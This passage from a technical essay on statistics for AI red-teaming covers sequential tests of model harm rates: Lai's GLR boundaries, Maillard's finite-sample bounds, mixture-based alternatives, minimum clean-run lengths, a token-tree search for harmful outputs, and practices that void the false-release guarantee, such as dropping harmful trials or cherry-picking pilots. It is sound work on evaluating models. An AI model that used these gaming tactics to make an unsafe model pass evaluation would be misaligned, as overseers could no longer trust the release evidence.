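and declare the model safe if the estimate is below the tolerance, or unsafe if it is above. The function g is positive, and g(t) grows like ln(1/t) as t falls to 0. (In the more general version, it grows like a constant times ln(1/t).) Since cn rises with every trial, the boundary g(cn) falls. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, a review of Lai's work, print the boundary as |log g(cn)|. This seems to be a slip, because it conflicts with their own condition that g(t) grows like |log t|. Lai's own form has no second logarithm.

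A rough argument shows where the boundary comes from. Suppose the evidence is still weak after n trials. The harm rate is then probably close to the tolerance, and finding out which side it is on will take roughly as many trials again, at a cost of about cn. These trials can at most prevent a wrong decision, which now has a probability of very roughly e^(−GLR). Further testing is therefore worthwhile only while e^(−GLR) is larger than cn. The two are equal when the GLR statistic is ln(1/(cn)).

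With g(t) = ln(1/t), the rule requires a likelihood ratio of 1/(cn) at trial n. If c is 1/10,000, this is 10,000 at the first trial, 100 at the hundredth, 20 at the five-hundredth, and 1 at the ten-thousandth. By then the team has spent as much on testing as a mistake would cost, and it should follow its estimate. The bets described earlier require a ratio of 20 at every trial.

The assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad is questionable for red-teaming, because most people would think releasing a dangerous model is much worse than holding back a safe one. Lai (1997) later allowed a general class of loss functions and priors in *On Optimal Stopping Problems in Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. The resulting tests are still fairly simple and use either GLR statistics or the mixtures Robbins had used for power-one tests.

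### Tests with and without an indifference zone

An *indifference zone* is a range of harm rates between clearly safe and clearly unsafe in which either decision is acceptable. For example, a team might consider a model unsafe if its harm rate is 1% or higher, safe if it is 0.5% or lower, and accept either decision in between.

Gideon Schwarz studied this problem in 1962. As Tartakovsky and colleagues describe it, his test stops when the evidence against either end of the zone is strong enough:

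n × the larger of I(p̂, 0.5%) and I(p̂, 1%) ≥ ln(1/c).

This boundary is constant, and at c = 1/10,000 it equals 9.21. A clean run reaches it after 917 trials. A run takes longest when its observed rate is about 0.72%, which fits the two ends equally badly. A run that stayed at this rate would last about 21,200 trials, more than twice as many as a wrong decision is worth.

Lai (1988), in *Nearly Optimal Sequential Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, replaces ln(1/c) with the falling boundary g(cn). With g(t) = ln(1/t), a clean run takes 338 trials, and no run can exceed about 2,880. If the indifference zone shrinks to a single point, the same formula gives a test without an indifference zone. Lai's method therefore covers two problems that had needed separate theories, one from Schwarz and one from Herman Chernoff.

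He showed that these tests are nearly optimal in two senses. They come close to the smallest possible Bayes risk for a large class of priors, so the team doesn't need to know the prior exactly. They also have nearly optimal frequentist properties, meaning that they do well at each harm rate separately. For a fixed zone, the average number of trials at a harm rate p behaves like

ln(1/c) / J(p)

as c goes to 0, where J(p) is the larger of the divergences from p to the two ends. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that, to a first approximation, no test with the same error probabilities can do better at any harm rate.

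The formula holds in the limit as c goes to 0, and it is inaccurate at c = 1/10,000. For a model at 0.72%, it gives the same 21,200 trials as for Schwarz's boundary, although Lai's rule must stop by 2,880. The two boundaries agree in the limit because ln(1/(cn)) and ln(1/c) differ by only ln n, which becomes negligible beside ln(1/c) as c shrinks, but is far from negligible at c = 1/10,000. The optimality theorems are a good reason to choose this kind of boundary, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many trials a test will need.

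The smallest achievable risk shrinks in proportion to c·ln(1/c) with a fixed indifference zone, but only in proportion to √c without one. At c = 1/10,000, ignoring constants, these are about 0.0009 and 0.01. The extra risk comes from models with harm rates too close to the tolerance to classify. After 10,000 trials, the standard error of a harm rate near 1% is about 0.1 percentage points, so a team can do little better than guess on a model at 0.98% or 1.02%. With a smooth prior, the probability of meeting such a model and the risk from guessing are both proportional to √c.

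### The chance of crossing on the wrong side

For a red team, the most useful result is the one about false releases. If the true harm rate p is above the tolerance, a false release requires that at some trial the estimate is below the tolerance and the evidence has reached the boundary:

P( p̂ ≤ p0 and n·I(p̂, p0) ≥ g(cn), for some n ).

Lai treats the mirror-image error, in which the true parameter is below the threshold and the estimate is above it. Counting harmless outputs instead of harmful ones turns one error into the other. He derives approximations, as c goes to 0, for the probability of the error he treats and for the mean and higher moments of the number of trials.

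These approximations hold uniformly as long as Δ²/c goes to infinity, where Δ is the distance between the true and the tolerated log-odds of harm. "Uniformly" means that the error of the approximation shrinks for all such harm rates together, including ones that move towards the tolerance as c falls. Telling a harm rate p from the tolerated rate p0 takes roughly p(1 − p)/(p − p0)² trials. The condition requires this number to be much smaller than 1/c, the number of trials at which the loss from testing equals the loss from a mistake. At c = 1/10,000, a model with a harm rate of 2% easily meets the condition, since about 200 trials are enough to tell it from a tolerated rate of 1%. A model at 1.1% would need about 10,900, so the theorem gives no useful protection against it.

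Maillard (2017), in *Boundary Crossing Probabilities for General Exponential Families*, restates the result in a form that shows the order of the probability. For g(t) = ln(1/t) and a single parameter, it is at most of order

c / (Δ² × √ln(Δ²/c)).

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound is proportional to the cost of a trial and inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the tolerance, so doubling the distance quarters it. A boundary with an extra term, g(t) = ln(1/t) + ξ·ln ln(1/t), divides the bound by a further factor of [ln(Δ²/c)]^ξ.

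Maillard came to the theorem from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Bandit researchers needed the same crossing probabilities and had been using weaker bounds. He found that Lai's stronger techniques had existed for three decades and that the field had apparently forgotten them. His version of the theorem adds explicit constants for finite samples.

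### How the proof works

The proof, as Maillard rewrites it, has to deal with two difficulties. The boundary moves, and the statistic uses a rate chosen in hindsight.

It first cuts the run into slices, each several times longer than the one before. If each slice starts at four times the trial number where the previous one started, a run of 10,000 trials has seven slices: trials 1 to 3, 4 to 15, 16 to 63, and so on. Within a slice, the boundary ln(1/(cn)) falls by at most ln 4, or 1.39, so one can treat it as nearly constant. The probability of ever crossing is at most the sum of the probabilities of crossing in each slice.

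The next step is a change of measure, which means calculating a probability under one distribution and then correcting for the difference from the true one. Here the proof moves from the true harm rate to the tolerance. A sequence with k harmful outputs in n trials is 2^k × (0.98/0.99)^(n − k) times as probable at a harm rate of 2% as at 1%. For a clean run of 338 trials, this factor is 0.032. In general, for runs that cross on the wrong side, the factor is at most

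exp(−A·n·Δ² − B·Δ·√(n·g(cn))),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the family. The factor is close to 1 in early slices and tiny in late ones. All the protection that comes from being far above the tolerance enters here.

The last step is to bound the chance of crossing when the harm rate is exactly at the tolerance. Because the best-fitting rate is chosen after seeing the data, a second change of measure replaces the distribution at the tolerance with a mixture of distributions around it, much like the mixed bets of 1976. When the GLR statistic reaches g, the data are at least e^g times as probable at the best-fitting rate as at the tolerance. Rates very close to the best-fitting one do almost as well, but they make up only a small share of the mixture, which reduces the ratio by a factor of about √g. The data are therefore at least on the order of e^g/√g times as probable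 under the mixture as at the tolerance, so the chance of crossing in a slice, at the tolerance, is at most of order e^(−g) × √g.

The mixture covers only a neighbourhood of the tolerance, so the proof needs a separate argument for runs whose estimate is further away. For those runs, Maillard uses a concentration bound, which limits how far an average can stray from its mean. The bound comes from the same kind of maximal inequality for martingales as Ville's. He chooses the neighbourhood just wide enough that an estimate falls outside it with probability about e^(−g).

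Finally, the proof adds up the slices. Since e^(−g(cn)) = cn, a slice near trial n contributes about cn, times a logarithmic term, times the factor from the first change of measure. In the early slices this factor hardly matters, and each contribution is about four times the previous one. In the late slices the factor shrinks faster than cn grows, so the contributions fall quickly. Lai bounded the ratio of neighbouring terms separately on each side of the peak, which makes both sides behave like geometric series. The total is therefore at most a small multiple of the largest term. Apart from logarithms, the peak lies near n = 1/Δ², where cn is c/Δ².

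Maillard shows that with one parameter, simply counting the slices would require an extra term in the boundary with ξ above 1.5 to make the crossing probability shrink faster than c. Comparing ratios, as in the last step, lowers the requirement to ξ above −0.5, so ln(1/t) alone is enough. Tartakovsky and colleagues give the same −0.5 in the condition on g in Lai's optimality theorem.

Maillard also found that Lai's original proof was "not entirely accurate", because it neglected estimates near the edge of the parameter set. A run with no harmful outputs lies exactly on that edge, since an observed rate of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity. A red team hoping for such a run is therefore safer calculating the probabilities directly.

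### The boundary at a tolerance of 1%

Direct calculation is easy for yes-or-no trials. Let the tolerance be 1%, c = 1/10,000, and g(t) = ln(1/t). The team checks after every trial, stops early only to release the model, and gives up after trial 10,000, when the boundary reaches zero.

With no harmful outputs, the GLR statistic rises by 0.01005 per trial. After 337 trials it is 3.387, just below the boundary of 3.390. After 338 trials it is 3.397, above the boundary of 3.387, so the team may release. With one harmful output, the earliest release is at trial 559, and with two it is at trial 717.

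| Trial | Boundary | Likelihood ratio needed | Most harmful outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 100 | no release possible |
| 338 | 3.39 | 29.6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 1.61 | 5 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 2 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The rule releases a safe model quickly. If harmful outputs arrive at a steady rate of 0.5%, the evidence reaches the boundary at around trial 1,300, while the bet at q = 0.5% needs about 1,940 trials for the same model.

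It is also good at catching clearly unsafe models. A model at 2%, twice the tolerance, gets through 338 trials without a harmful output with probability 0.98^338, or 0.11%. Later chances of release add little, so the probability of a false release over all 10,000 trials is about 0.12%. For a model at 1.5%, it is about 1%. The order formula, taken at face value, gives 0.007% for the 2% model, about 18 times too small, because it leaves out a constant that matters when harms are rare.

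Closer to the tolerance, the protection disappears. A model at 1.1% shows 99 or fewer harmful outputs in 10,000 trials about 16% of the time, and some further runs cross the boundary earlier. For a model at exactly 1%, the probability of a false release grows as follows:

- 3.3% at trial 338, the chance of a clean run.
- 4.6% by trial 559, after adding runs with one harmful output.
- 5.6% by trial 717, after adding runs with two.
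- At least 49% by trial 10,000, because about half of all runs end with fewer harmful outputs than the 100 expected.

The last figure is a minimum, since some runs cross earlier and then drift back above 1%. If ties count as releases, as they do in Lai's definition of a crossing, the figure rises to 53%. A team that also stops early to declare models unsafe would release fewer models, but still roughly half of those at exactly 1%.

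The boundary is very low by then. From about trial 2,600 it is below 1.35, the level of an ordinary 5% test with no correction for repeated looks. At trial 10,000, this rule allows 99 harmful outputs, while an exact 5% test planned for that one look would allow 83. Lowering the cost per trial to c = 1/1,000,000 delays the point where the boundary reaches zero to trial 1,000,000, but a model exactly at the 1% tolerance still passes about half the time.

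None of this contradicts Lai's theorems. Δ is zero at the tolerance, so the condition that Δ²/c goes to infinity fails there. The Bayes risk averages over harm rates, and a smooth prior gives so little weight to models very near 1% that guessing about them adds little to the risk. But the prior may not be smooth in practice. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it seems just good enough will produce many models close to the tolerance, where the rule performs worst.

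A team that wants a guarantee for every model at or above 1% has to change the procedure. It could keep the boundary but end testing at trial 700, which would leave only the first two chances of release and limit the probability of a false release to 4.6%. But a model at 0.5%, half the tolerance, would then pass only 29% of the time.

It could also introduce an indifference zone by using the same rule to test against 0.5% while still treating 1% as the limit. Release then takes at least 572 trials, and a model at exactly 1% has twice the rate being tested against. Its probability of a false release over 10,000 trials drops from about half to about 0.4%. The drawback is that models between 0.5% and 1% meet the tolerance but often fail the test. Even a model at exactly 0.5% has only about a 50% chance of passing.

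The third choice is a different boundary, based on the even mixture of bets from 0 to 1%. It needs 449 clean trials instead of 338, but it keeps the probability of a false release at or below 5% for every harm rate of 1% or more, with no indifference zone and no limit on the number of trials.

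## Finite samples, rare harms and clean results

Lai's 1988 theorems give the order of the false release probability as the cost of a trial, c, goes to zero, but not the constant in front of it. In the earlier example, leaving out that constant made the formula's estimate about 18 times too small. A team that has to defend a release needs a bound that holds for the number of trials it can run, with every constant written out.

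### Maillard's finite-sample theorem

Maillard set out to supply such a bound in a 2017 preprint, published in 2018. His theorem applies to red-teaming without having to be mirrored. It assumes that the true mean lies above a threshold, and it bounds the chance that the estimate ever falls below that threshold with enough evidence to cross the boundary. In red-teaming, the mean is the harm rate and the threshold is the tolerance, so this event is a false release.

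As in Lai's proof, he cuts the run into slices. Let n be the first trial of a slice and N the last. Then the probability of a false release is at most

C × Σ exp(−A·n·Δ² − B·Δ·√(n·g(cn)) − g(cN)) × √g(cN),

where the sum runs over the slices and Δ is again the distance between the true and tolerated log-odds of harm. The constants A and B, which Lai left unspecified, can now be as large as v/2 and v·√(2/V). Here v and V are the smallest and largest variance that a single trial can have within an allowed range of harm rates. The theorem counts only runs whose estimate stays inside that range.

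The boundary must also meet two conditions. As n grows, g(cn)/n must not rise and n·g(cn) must not fall. For the boundary ln(1/(cn)) with c = 1/10,000, the second condition holds only up to trial 3,679.

When several kinds of harm are scored at once, Lai's result covers only estimates within a cone of directions, and his bound goes to infinity as the cone widens. Maillard covers the whole space with a finite number of cones and adds up their contributions, though this matters little with one yes-or-no score, which has only two directions. He also reworked the concentration step to close the gap at the edge of the parameter set. By his account, his bound applies once 1/c reaches about a hundred times a constant that depends on the problem, while the original argument could need a factor of e^15, or more than three million.

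### The constant for yes-or-no trials

For harm rates between m and 1 − m, Maillard prints the leading constant as

C = 2 × (1/(8m³(1 − m)³) + 1).

At m = 1% this is about 258,000, and at m = 0.1% it is about 250 million.

The printed form is a special case. His general expression for one parameter is

C = 2 × (2 × max{2V²/(ρv³), V^(3/2)/v², 2V^(5/2)/v³} + 1),

where ρ is a margin, measured in log-odds, between the true harm rate and the edge of the allowed range. For yes-or-no trials V = 1/4 and v = m(1 − m), so the first term in the maximum is 1/(8ρv³) and the third is 1/(16v³). The printed constant uses the third, which is the largest only if ρ is at least 2. With a smaller margin, C is 2 × (1/(4ρm³(1 − m)³) + 1), which is bigger.

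This matters at m = 1%, where a model with a harm rate of 2% is only 0.70 from 1% in log-odds, so the constant is about 730,000 instead of 258,000. But m = 1% doesn't work with a tolerance of 1% anyway, because a false release requires an estimate below 1% and the theorem would cover no false releases. The range has to extend well below the tolerance. With m = 0.1%, the model at 2% is 3.0 from the edge in log-odds, and the printed constant of 250 million is correct.

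In the earlier example, c = 1/10,000 and the model is at 2%. Even if A and B take their largest values, trials 1,024 to 2,047 alone contribute about 0.18 to the sum. Multiplying this by the constant gives an upper bound of about 45 million on a probability that is about 0.12% when calculated directly. The bound drops below 5% only if 1/c exceeds 100 trillion trials.

Maillard also gives a simpler corollary for this falling boundary, but in this example it applies only once 1/c reaches about 22 million. In his own illustration the required value is less than 945, because he assumes that B·Δ is 0.3, while here it is 0.002.

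The bound is so loose because the proof replaces the divergence with parabolas based on the smallest and largest variances in the range. The variance of a trial grows 250-fold as the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 50%. Capping the range at 4% lowers the constant to about 17 million, but the bound is still in the millions. Maillard wrote for bandit researchers, who mainly need to know how fast the crossing probability shrinks as the number of rounds grows. His theorem works well for that purpose, but a release decision also depends on the constant.

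### Clean runs lie on the edge

A run with no harmful outputs gives an estimated harm rate of zero, which is on the edge of the parameter set and outside every range the theorem allows. In the example, such runs account for about nine-tenths of all false releases of the model with a 2% harm rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the risk of false release, and its bound on the rest is useless.

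Maillard discusses this case. The estimate has finite log-odds only once the data contain at least one of each outcome. The chance of seeing no 1s in n trials is (1 − μ)^n, where μ is the true mean, and he describes the number of trials needed to make this chance small as "essentially a constant". In his example the mean is 0.9, and three trials bring the chance down to one in a thousand. At a harm rate of 1%, the same reduction takes 688 trials. A red team that treats the clean run separately must again calculate (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the fixed-sample rule.

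In a footnote he suggests smoothing the estimate instead. The Laplace estimate starts the count with one outcome of each kind, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate with half of each. After 338 clean trials, these give harm rates of 0.29% and 0.15% rather than zero. But his proof covers only the unsmoothed estimate, so a team that uses a smoothed one can't rely on the proof's guarantee.

### Boundaries that work at finite samples

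Other researchers have kept the GLR statistic, or a mixture close to it, and derived boundaries that a team can compute. Unlike Lai's boundary, these limit the false release probability to α even for a model exactly at the tolerance.

The simplest to state is in Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*. They consider any boundary g(n) that never falls and for which g(n)/n shrinks to zero without ever rising. (Lai's boundary falls, so their theorem doesn't cover it.) The probability that the GLR statistic ever crosses on the wrong side is then at most

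Σ (k = 1 to ∞) exp(−g(η^k)/η),

for whichever η above 1 makes the sum smallest. The proof again uses slices, each η times as long as the one before, and bounds the crossing probability in each slice with a single bet. One boundary that satisfies the conditions is

g(n) = b × [ln(1/α) + 2·ln(1 + log_b n)],

where b is any constant above 1 that the team picks in advance. It rises only like ln ln n, which is about as slowly as the law of the iterated logarithm permits. The sum comes to at most 0.645α, so the rule is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. At a tolerance of 1% and α of 5%, with b at its best value of about 1.2, release takes about 1,240 clean trials.

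Shin and colleagues get a lower boundary by restricting the best-fitting rate to values at or below some q that is itself below the tolerance. A constant boundary g is then enough. The false release probability is at most

k × exp(−g·(D/g)^(1/k)), with D = I(q, p0),

for whichever whole number k makes this smallest (provided D is below g). With q = 0.1%, D is 0.0067 and g works out to 7.96, which a clean run reaches after 792 trials. An older bound by Gary Lorden, (1 + g/D) × e^(−g), would require a boundary of 10.33 and 1,028 trials. The restriction doesn't weaken the guarantee against unsafe models. It does mean that a model with a harm rate between 0.1% and 1% may wait a very long time for release, or never get it.

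Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, wanted a bound that adds up evidence from many slot machines at once, each with its own payoff rate. For a single source of yes-or-no data, their rule rejects the tolerance when

n·I(p̂, p0) − 3·ln(1 + ln n) ≥ T(ln(1/α)).

The function T has to be computed numerically. For x ≥ 5 it is close to x + 4·ln(1 + x + √(2x)). At α = 5%, x is 3.0, below that range, and T is close to 13. The result holds for every one-parameter exponential family, and Kaufmann and Koolen observe that this generality makes the threshold too high by something of order 10. The excess matters little if each observation carries a lot of evidence. But at a tolerance of 1%, a harmless output adds only 0.01 to the GLR statistic, so each extra unit of threshold requires about 100 more clean trials,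 and release takes roughly 1,900 in total.

The smoothing that Maillard suggested in his footnote becomes part of the theorem in Chowdhury, Saux and colleagues (2022), in *Bregman Deviations of Generic Exponential Families*. (Maillard is one of the colleagues.) The team picks a constant s in advance, which acts like s extra trials with results exactly at the tolerance. The smoothed estimate is

p̃ = (X_n + s·p0)/(n + s),

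and the tolerance drops out of the confidence set when

(n + s)·I(p̃, p0) > ln(1/α) + γ.

The last term, γ, is what they call the Bregman information gain:

γ = ln [ ∫ exp(−s·I(p0, θ)) dθ / ∫ exp(−(n + s)·I(p̃, θ)) dθ ],

where both integrals run over all log-odds of harm. The conditions are that the observations are independent draws from one member of the family, that γ is finite, and that s doesn't change during the run. Release requires every harm rate from 1% upwards to have dropped out, and in runs with few harmful outputs 1% is the last of these to go.

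For yes-or-no data, this rule is a mixture of bets whose weights on the harm rate follow a beta distribution with parameters s·p0 and s·(1 − p0). Howard and colleagues had already worked out boundaries for beta mixtures. With s = 1, a clean run needs 305 trials, because γ is then 0.006. After a single harmful output, γ is about 3.7 and release has to wait until trial 994. These weights put about four-fifths of the stake on harm rates below one in ten billion, and the first harmful output wipes out nearly all of it. With s = 100, a clean run needs 473 trials and a run with one harmful output needs 718. The choice of s clearly matters for rare harms, although Chowdhury and colleagues found that it makes little difference over a wide range of values.

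The table gives the earliest trial at which each rule permits release, at a tolerance of 1% and α of 5%.

| Rule | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 299 | 473 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, s = 1 | 305 | 994 |
| Even mixture, 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, s = 100 | 473 | 718 |
| Shin and colleagues, q = 0.1% | 792 | 1,134 |
| Shin and colleagues, rising boundary | about 1,240 | about 1,630 |
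| Kaufmann and Koolen | roughly 1,900 | roughly 2,300 |

The mixtures do better than the GLR boundaries throughout, and Shin and colleagues partly explain why. For each of their constant GLR boundaries, they construct a mixture of finitely many bets that reaches its own threshold no later, whatever the data. In very long runs the comparison can change, because γ grows like half the logarithm of n while the rising GLR boundary grows only like ln ln n. But a thousand trials is still a short run for rare harms, because the expected number of harmful outputs determines how well large-sample theory works, and a model at the tolerance would produce only ten on average.

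The even mixture is a sensible default for a red team counting harmful outputs. A team that is very confident in its model could save up to 144 trials by using a small s, if it accepts a long wait after the first harmful output.

### The number of trials that no boundary can reduce

No rule in the table releases after fewer than 299 trials, and no valid rule could. A team that would release after n clean trials has a false release probability of at least (1 − p0)^n for a model at the tolerance, so it needs

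n ≥ ln(1/α) / ln(1/(1 − p0)), or roughly ln(1/α)/p0.

Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises the minimum in this formula about tenfold, whereas making α ten times smaller, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it only from 299 to 528.

The first column of figures below gives the minimum that Kaur calculates for rarer harms. The other columns apply the even mixture and a bet at half the tolerance, with α at 5% throughout.

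| Tolerance | Clean trials, one planned look | Clean trials, even mixture | Average trials for a model at half the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 449 | about 1,940 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,500 | about 19,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 45,000 | about 195,000 |

Allowing evaluators to check the results after every trial raises the required length of a clean run by about half, whatever the tolerance. The tolerance itself has a much larger effect on that length.

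Existing test sets are much too small for the lower rows. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on the 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time, on the 313 in StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and on the largest set 12% of the time. At a harm rate of 0.01%, it would pass even the largest set 81% of the time. These harm rates are assumptions, not measurements of real models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, but readers can check the figures themselves, since they all come from (1 − p)^n.

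A clean result also provides little evidence about which of two low harm rates is the true one. Kaur compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 clean trials is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a 43% chance.

Kaur derives how much evidence a team needs before release from how bad it would be to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. Suppose the first mistake is 100 times as bad, and the team initially considers a given harm rate and half that rate equally likely. It should then release only if the data are at least 100 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. A clean run meets this requirement after 915 trials if the higher rate is 1%, after 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and after 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 prompts,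 a clean run can't halve the odds of the higher rate once that rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

This seems right for evaluations that count harmful outputs. The argument assumes roughly independent trials with a fixed harm rate and uses only a yes-or-no result from each trial. Kaur says that a method of eliciting harm in fewer than about 1/p trials would change the limit, and she calls whether such a method exists the most important open question about her results.

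### Searching the output tree

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester who can see these probabilities can learn more than whether one sampled answer was harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to bound the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully.

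The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The method assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. When the search reaches a harmful beginning, it can therefore count the probability of the whole branch without exploring further. The total for the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it leaves out any harmful branches the search hasn't found.

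The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with the model's internal activations. They record these on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. They then extend the partial answers that are both fairly probable and close to that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower, but still correct.

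The experiments used small open models with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per run. In one, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer was counted as harmful if it contained any of three terms. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound on the probability of one was zero. The tree search proved a positive lower bound at every setting, ranging from about 4 × 10^(−19) to 6 × 10^(−7) depending mainly on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In another case, the search found an odd token that sampling would almost never have found. The token was improbable but always among the model's ten most likely choices, and choosing it led to harmful answers.

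These are lower bounds, so they can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Every answer with a harmful beginning counts as harmful, but an answer that begins harmlessly may still turn harmful later. In principle, a tester could get an upper bound by subtracting the total probability of complete harmless answers from 1. But at ordinary temperatures, the probability is spread over so many answers that a limited search would cover little of it.

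Nazeri and colleagues still rely on sampling and the Clopper–Pearson formula for upper bounds. In the explosives experiment, the upper bounds were between 3.8% and 5.2%, tens of thousands of times higher than even the best lower bound. They are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The lower bounds involve no sampling error and can only rise as the search continues, so the tester may stop at any time.

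At a tolerance of 1%, the search has limited use even as evidence against release, because a lower bound of 6 × 10^(−7) would show a violation only if the tolerance were below that bound. The search also covers a single prompt, while the harm rate is an average over all the prompts a red team might draw. The researchers plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. For now, its main use is to find rare harmful answers that developers can train the model to avoid.

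## Which stopping rules the guarantee covers

A team that uses one of these finite-sample boundaries may stop testing for any reason. Take the even mixture of bets from 0 to 1%, with a tolerance of 1%. The argument has three steps:

1. The team releases a model only if the evidence has reached 20. Call this the *release condition*.
2. If the model is unsafe, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. Call this the *crossing bound*.
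3. Therefore the probability of a false release is at most 5%.

These steps don't depend on the reason for stopping. A false release can happen only if the evidence reaches 20 for an unsafe model, which happens in at most 5% of runs on unsafe models. Stopping early can't raise that limit, because it can only prevent the evidence from reaching 20.

### Harmless reasons to stop

Suppose a team bets at q = 0.5% and can afford only 600 trials. Release then requires the first 595 trials to produce no harmful output, and a model at exactly 1% has a 0.99^595, or 0.25%, chance of doing this. The small budget therefore makes a false release much less likely than the promised 5% limit. If one of those 595 outputs is harmful and the rest of the 600 are harmless, the evidence ends at 10.2 and the team can't release. It may resume testing if it finds more money, and it can release at trial 734 if all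 the new outputs are harmless.

The guarantee also holds if evaluators stop because they are bored or have reached a deadline. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which uses an e-process to test whether vision-language models understand price charts, lists "the budget ran out" and "the run looked done" among the valid stopping rules.

The guarantee also covers stopping on a manager's order, even if the manager is self-interested. One of the 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, an outsourced red teamer in China, had generated fake news of a weather disaster. The company's leaders first thought it might work as social media promotion, but later they angrily ordered the team to halt the attacks. According to the red teamer, they wanted the defenders to win. An order like this may hide a fault, but it can't cause a false release as long as the company still applies the release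 condition. The danger is that the leaders then release the model anyway. If a company accepts whatever evidence it has on launch day, it will release every unsafe model.

The reason for stopping can also come from outside the test, such as a competitor's launch. The crossing bound covers the highest value the evidence reaches, so it still holds if a team's evidence reaches 20, falls to 8 with further testing, and the team releases anyway. That release would be unwise, since the later trials are a warning. But a team that wants to multiply its evidence by another team's must use the value at which it stopped, and must have based its decision to stop only on past results. The highest value isn't a valid e-value, because its expected value under the hypothesis can be far above 1.

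### Changes that break the argument

**Moving the tolerance.** Suppose a team sees 5 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials. With the even mixture, the evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more is only 2.5, but the 95% upper limit from the corresponding confidence sequence is 1.4%. The team could raise its tolerance to 1.5% and release. The 95% guarantee would still cover the statement "the harm rate is below 1.5%", because a confidence sequence tests every tolerance at once. But the team would not have met the release condition for the 1% tolerance it originally promised. A model with a harm rate of 1.2% would be unsafe by that standard, and nothing would now limit the chance of releasing it.

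**Dropping awkward trials.** After a harmful output, someone may argue that the prompt was unfair and strike out the trial. With the even mixture, a model at exactly 1% normally has a 1.1% chance of release by trial 449. If the team may strike out one harmful output, the chance is 6.0% by trial 450, and with two it is 17% by trial 451. The crossing bound doesn't apply once trials are struck out this way, because it covers the evidence from all the trials. A team can safely exclude trials under a rule fixed beforehand that doesn't depend on the output, such as skipping duplicate prompts.

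**Unrecorded pilot runs.** The guarantee still holds after a pilot if the team never counts the pilot's trials. The team may even use the pilot to choose q, because the official trials are new data. The guarantee can fail if the team counts the pilot only when it went well. Suppose a team bets at q = 0.5%, runs 100 pilot trials on a model whose true rate is exactly 1%, and counts them only if they were clean. With no limit on later testing, the probability of a false release is then about 6.2%. If the team repeats the pilot until one is clean and counts that one, the probability is 8.3%. The crossing bound fails in both cases because counting a clean pilot starts the official run with evidence of 1.65 instead of 1.

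**Choosing the best of several statistics.** A team might track the four bets compared earlier (q = 0, 0.1% and 0.5%, and the even mixture) and release as soon as any of them reaches 20. The 5% bound holds for each bet alone but not for the best of the four. Under this rule, a model whose true rate is exactly 1% is released by trial 842 with probability 6.1%. The team can use all four bets and keep the 5% bound by releasing when their average reaches 20, or equivalently when their sum reaches 80.

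Pooling harm categories after seeing the results can hide a high harm rate in one of them. Suppose 4 of 100 cyberattack prompts produce harmful outputs, while 1,900 prompts on other topics produce none. The pooled rate is 0.2%, and the evidence that it is below 1% is about 3,900. This evidence is valid for the harm rate averaged over that mix of prompts, but the crossing bound does not protect against a high rate for cyberattacks alone. Five categories also give 31 possible pools, and a team that searches them for one that passes is again choosing the best of several statistics.

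A stricter policy is to release only if every category reaches 20 on its own evidence. This policy needs no correction for the number of categories, because if any category is unsafe, a false release requires that category to reach 20, which has a probability of at most 5%. Five categories then need at least 2,245 clean trials in total, instead of 449.

A team also can't pass a system by ending an adaptive search before its full budget is used and declaring that it would have found nothing, though it can stop early if it finds a failure. Zhou and colleagues studied this problem with their "auditor's null", the hypothesis that the auditor will find a failing group of inputs within a budget of m trials. They proved that an anytime-valid test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of passing even a sound system before trial m, because the auditor might still find a failure in the remaining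 trials.

### Patching and retesting

Each patch creates a new hypothesis, that the new version is unsafe, so the team has to reset its evidence to 1. It should preferably use fresh prompts, since a patch may fix the fault only on the prompts that exposed it.

If the team does this correctly, each test has a false release probability of at most 5%. But suppose the patches don't work, and the team tests twenty unsafe versions independently, each with a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

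1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

Even if all twenty tests are run properly, the crossing bound limits the chance of a false crossing to 5% for each version separately, but the team releases if *any* version crosses. If the tests aren't independent, adding up the probabilities only limits the chance of a false release to 20 × 5% = 100%, so it gives no protection.

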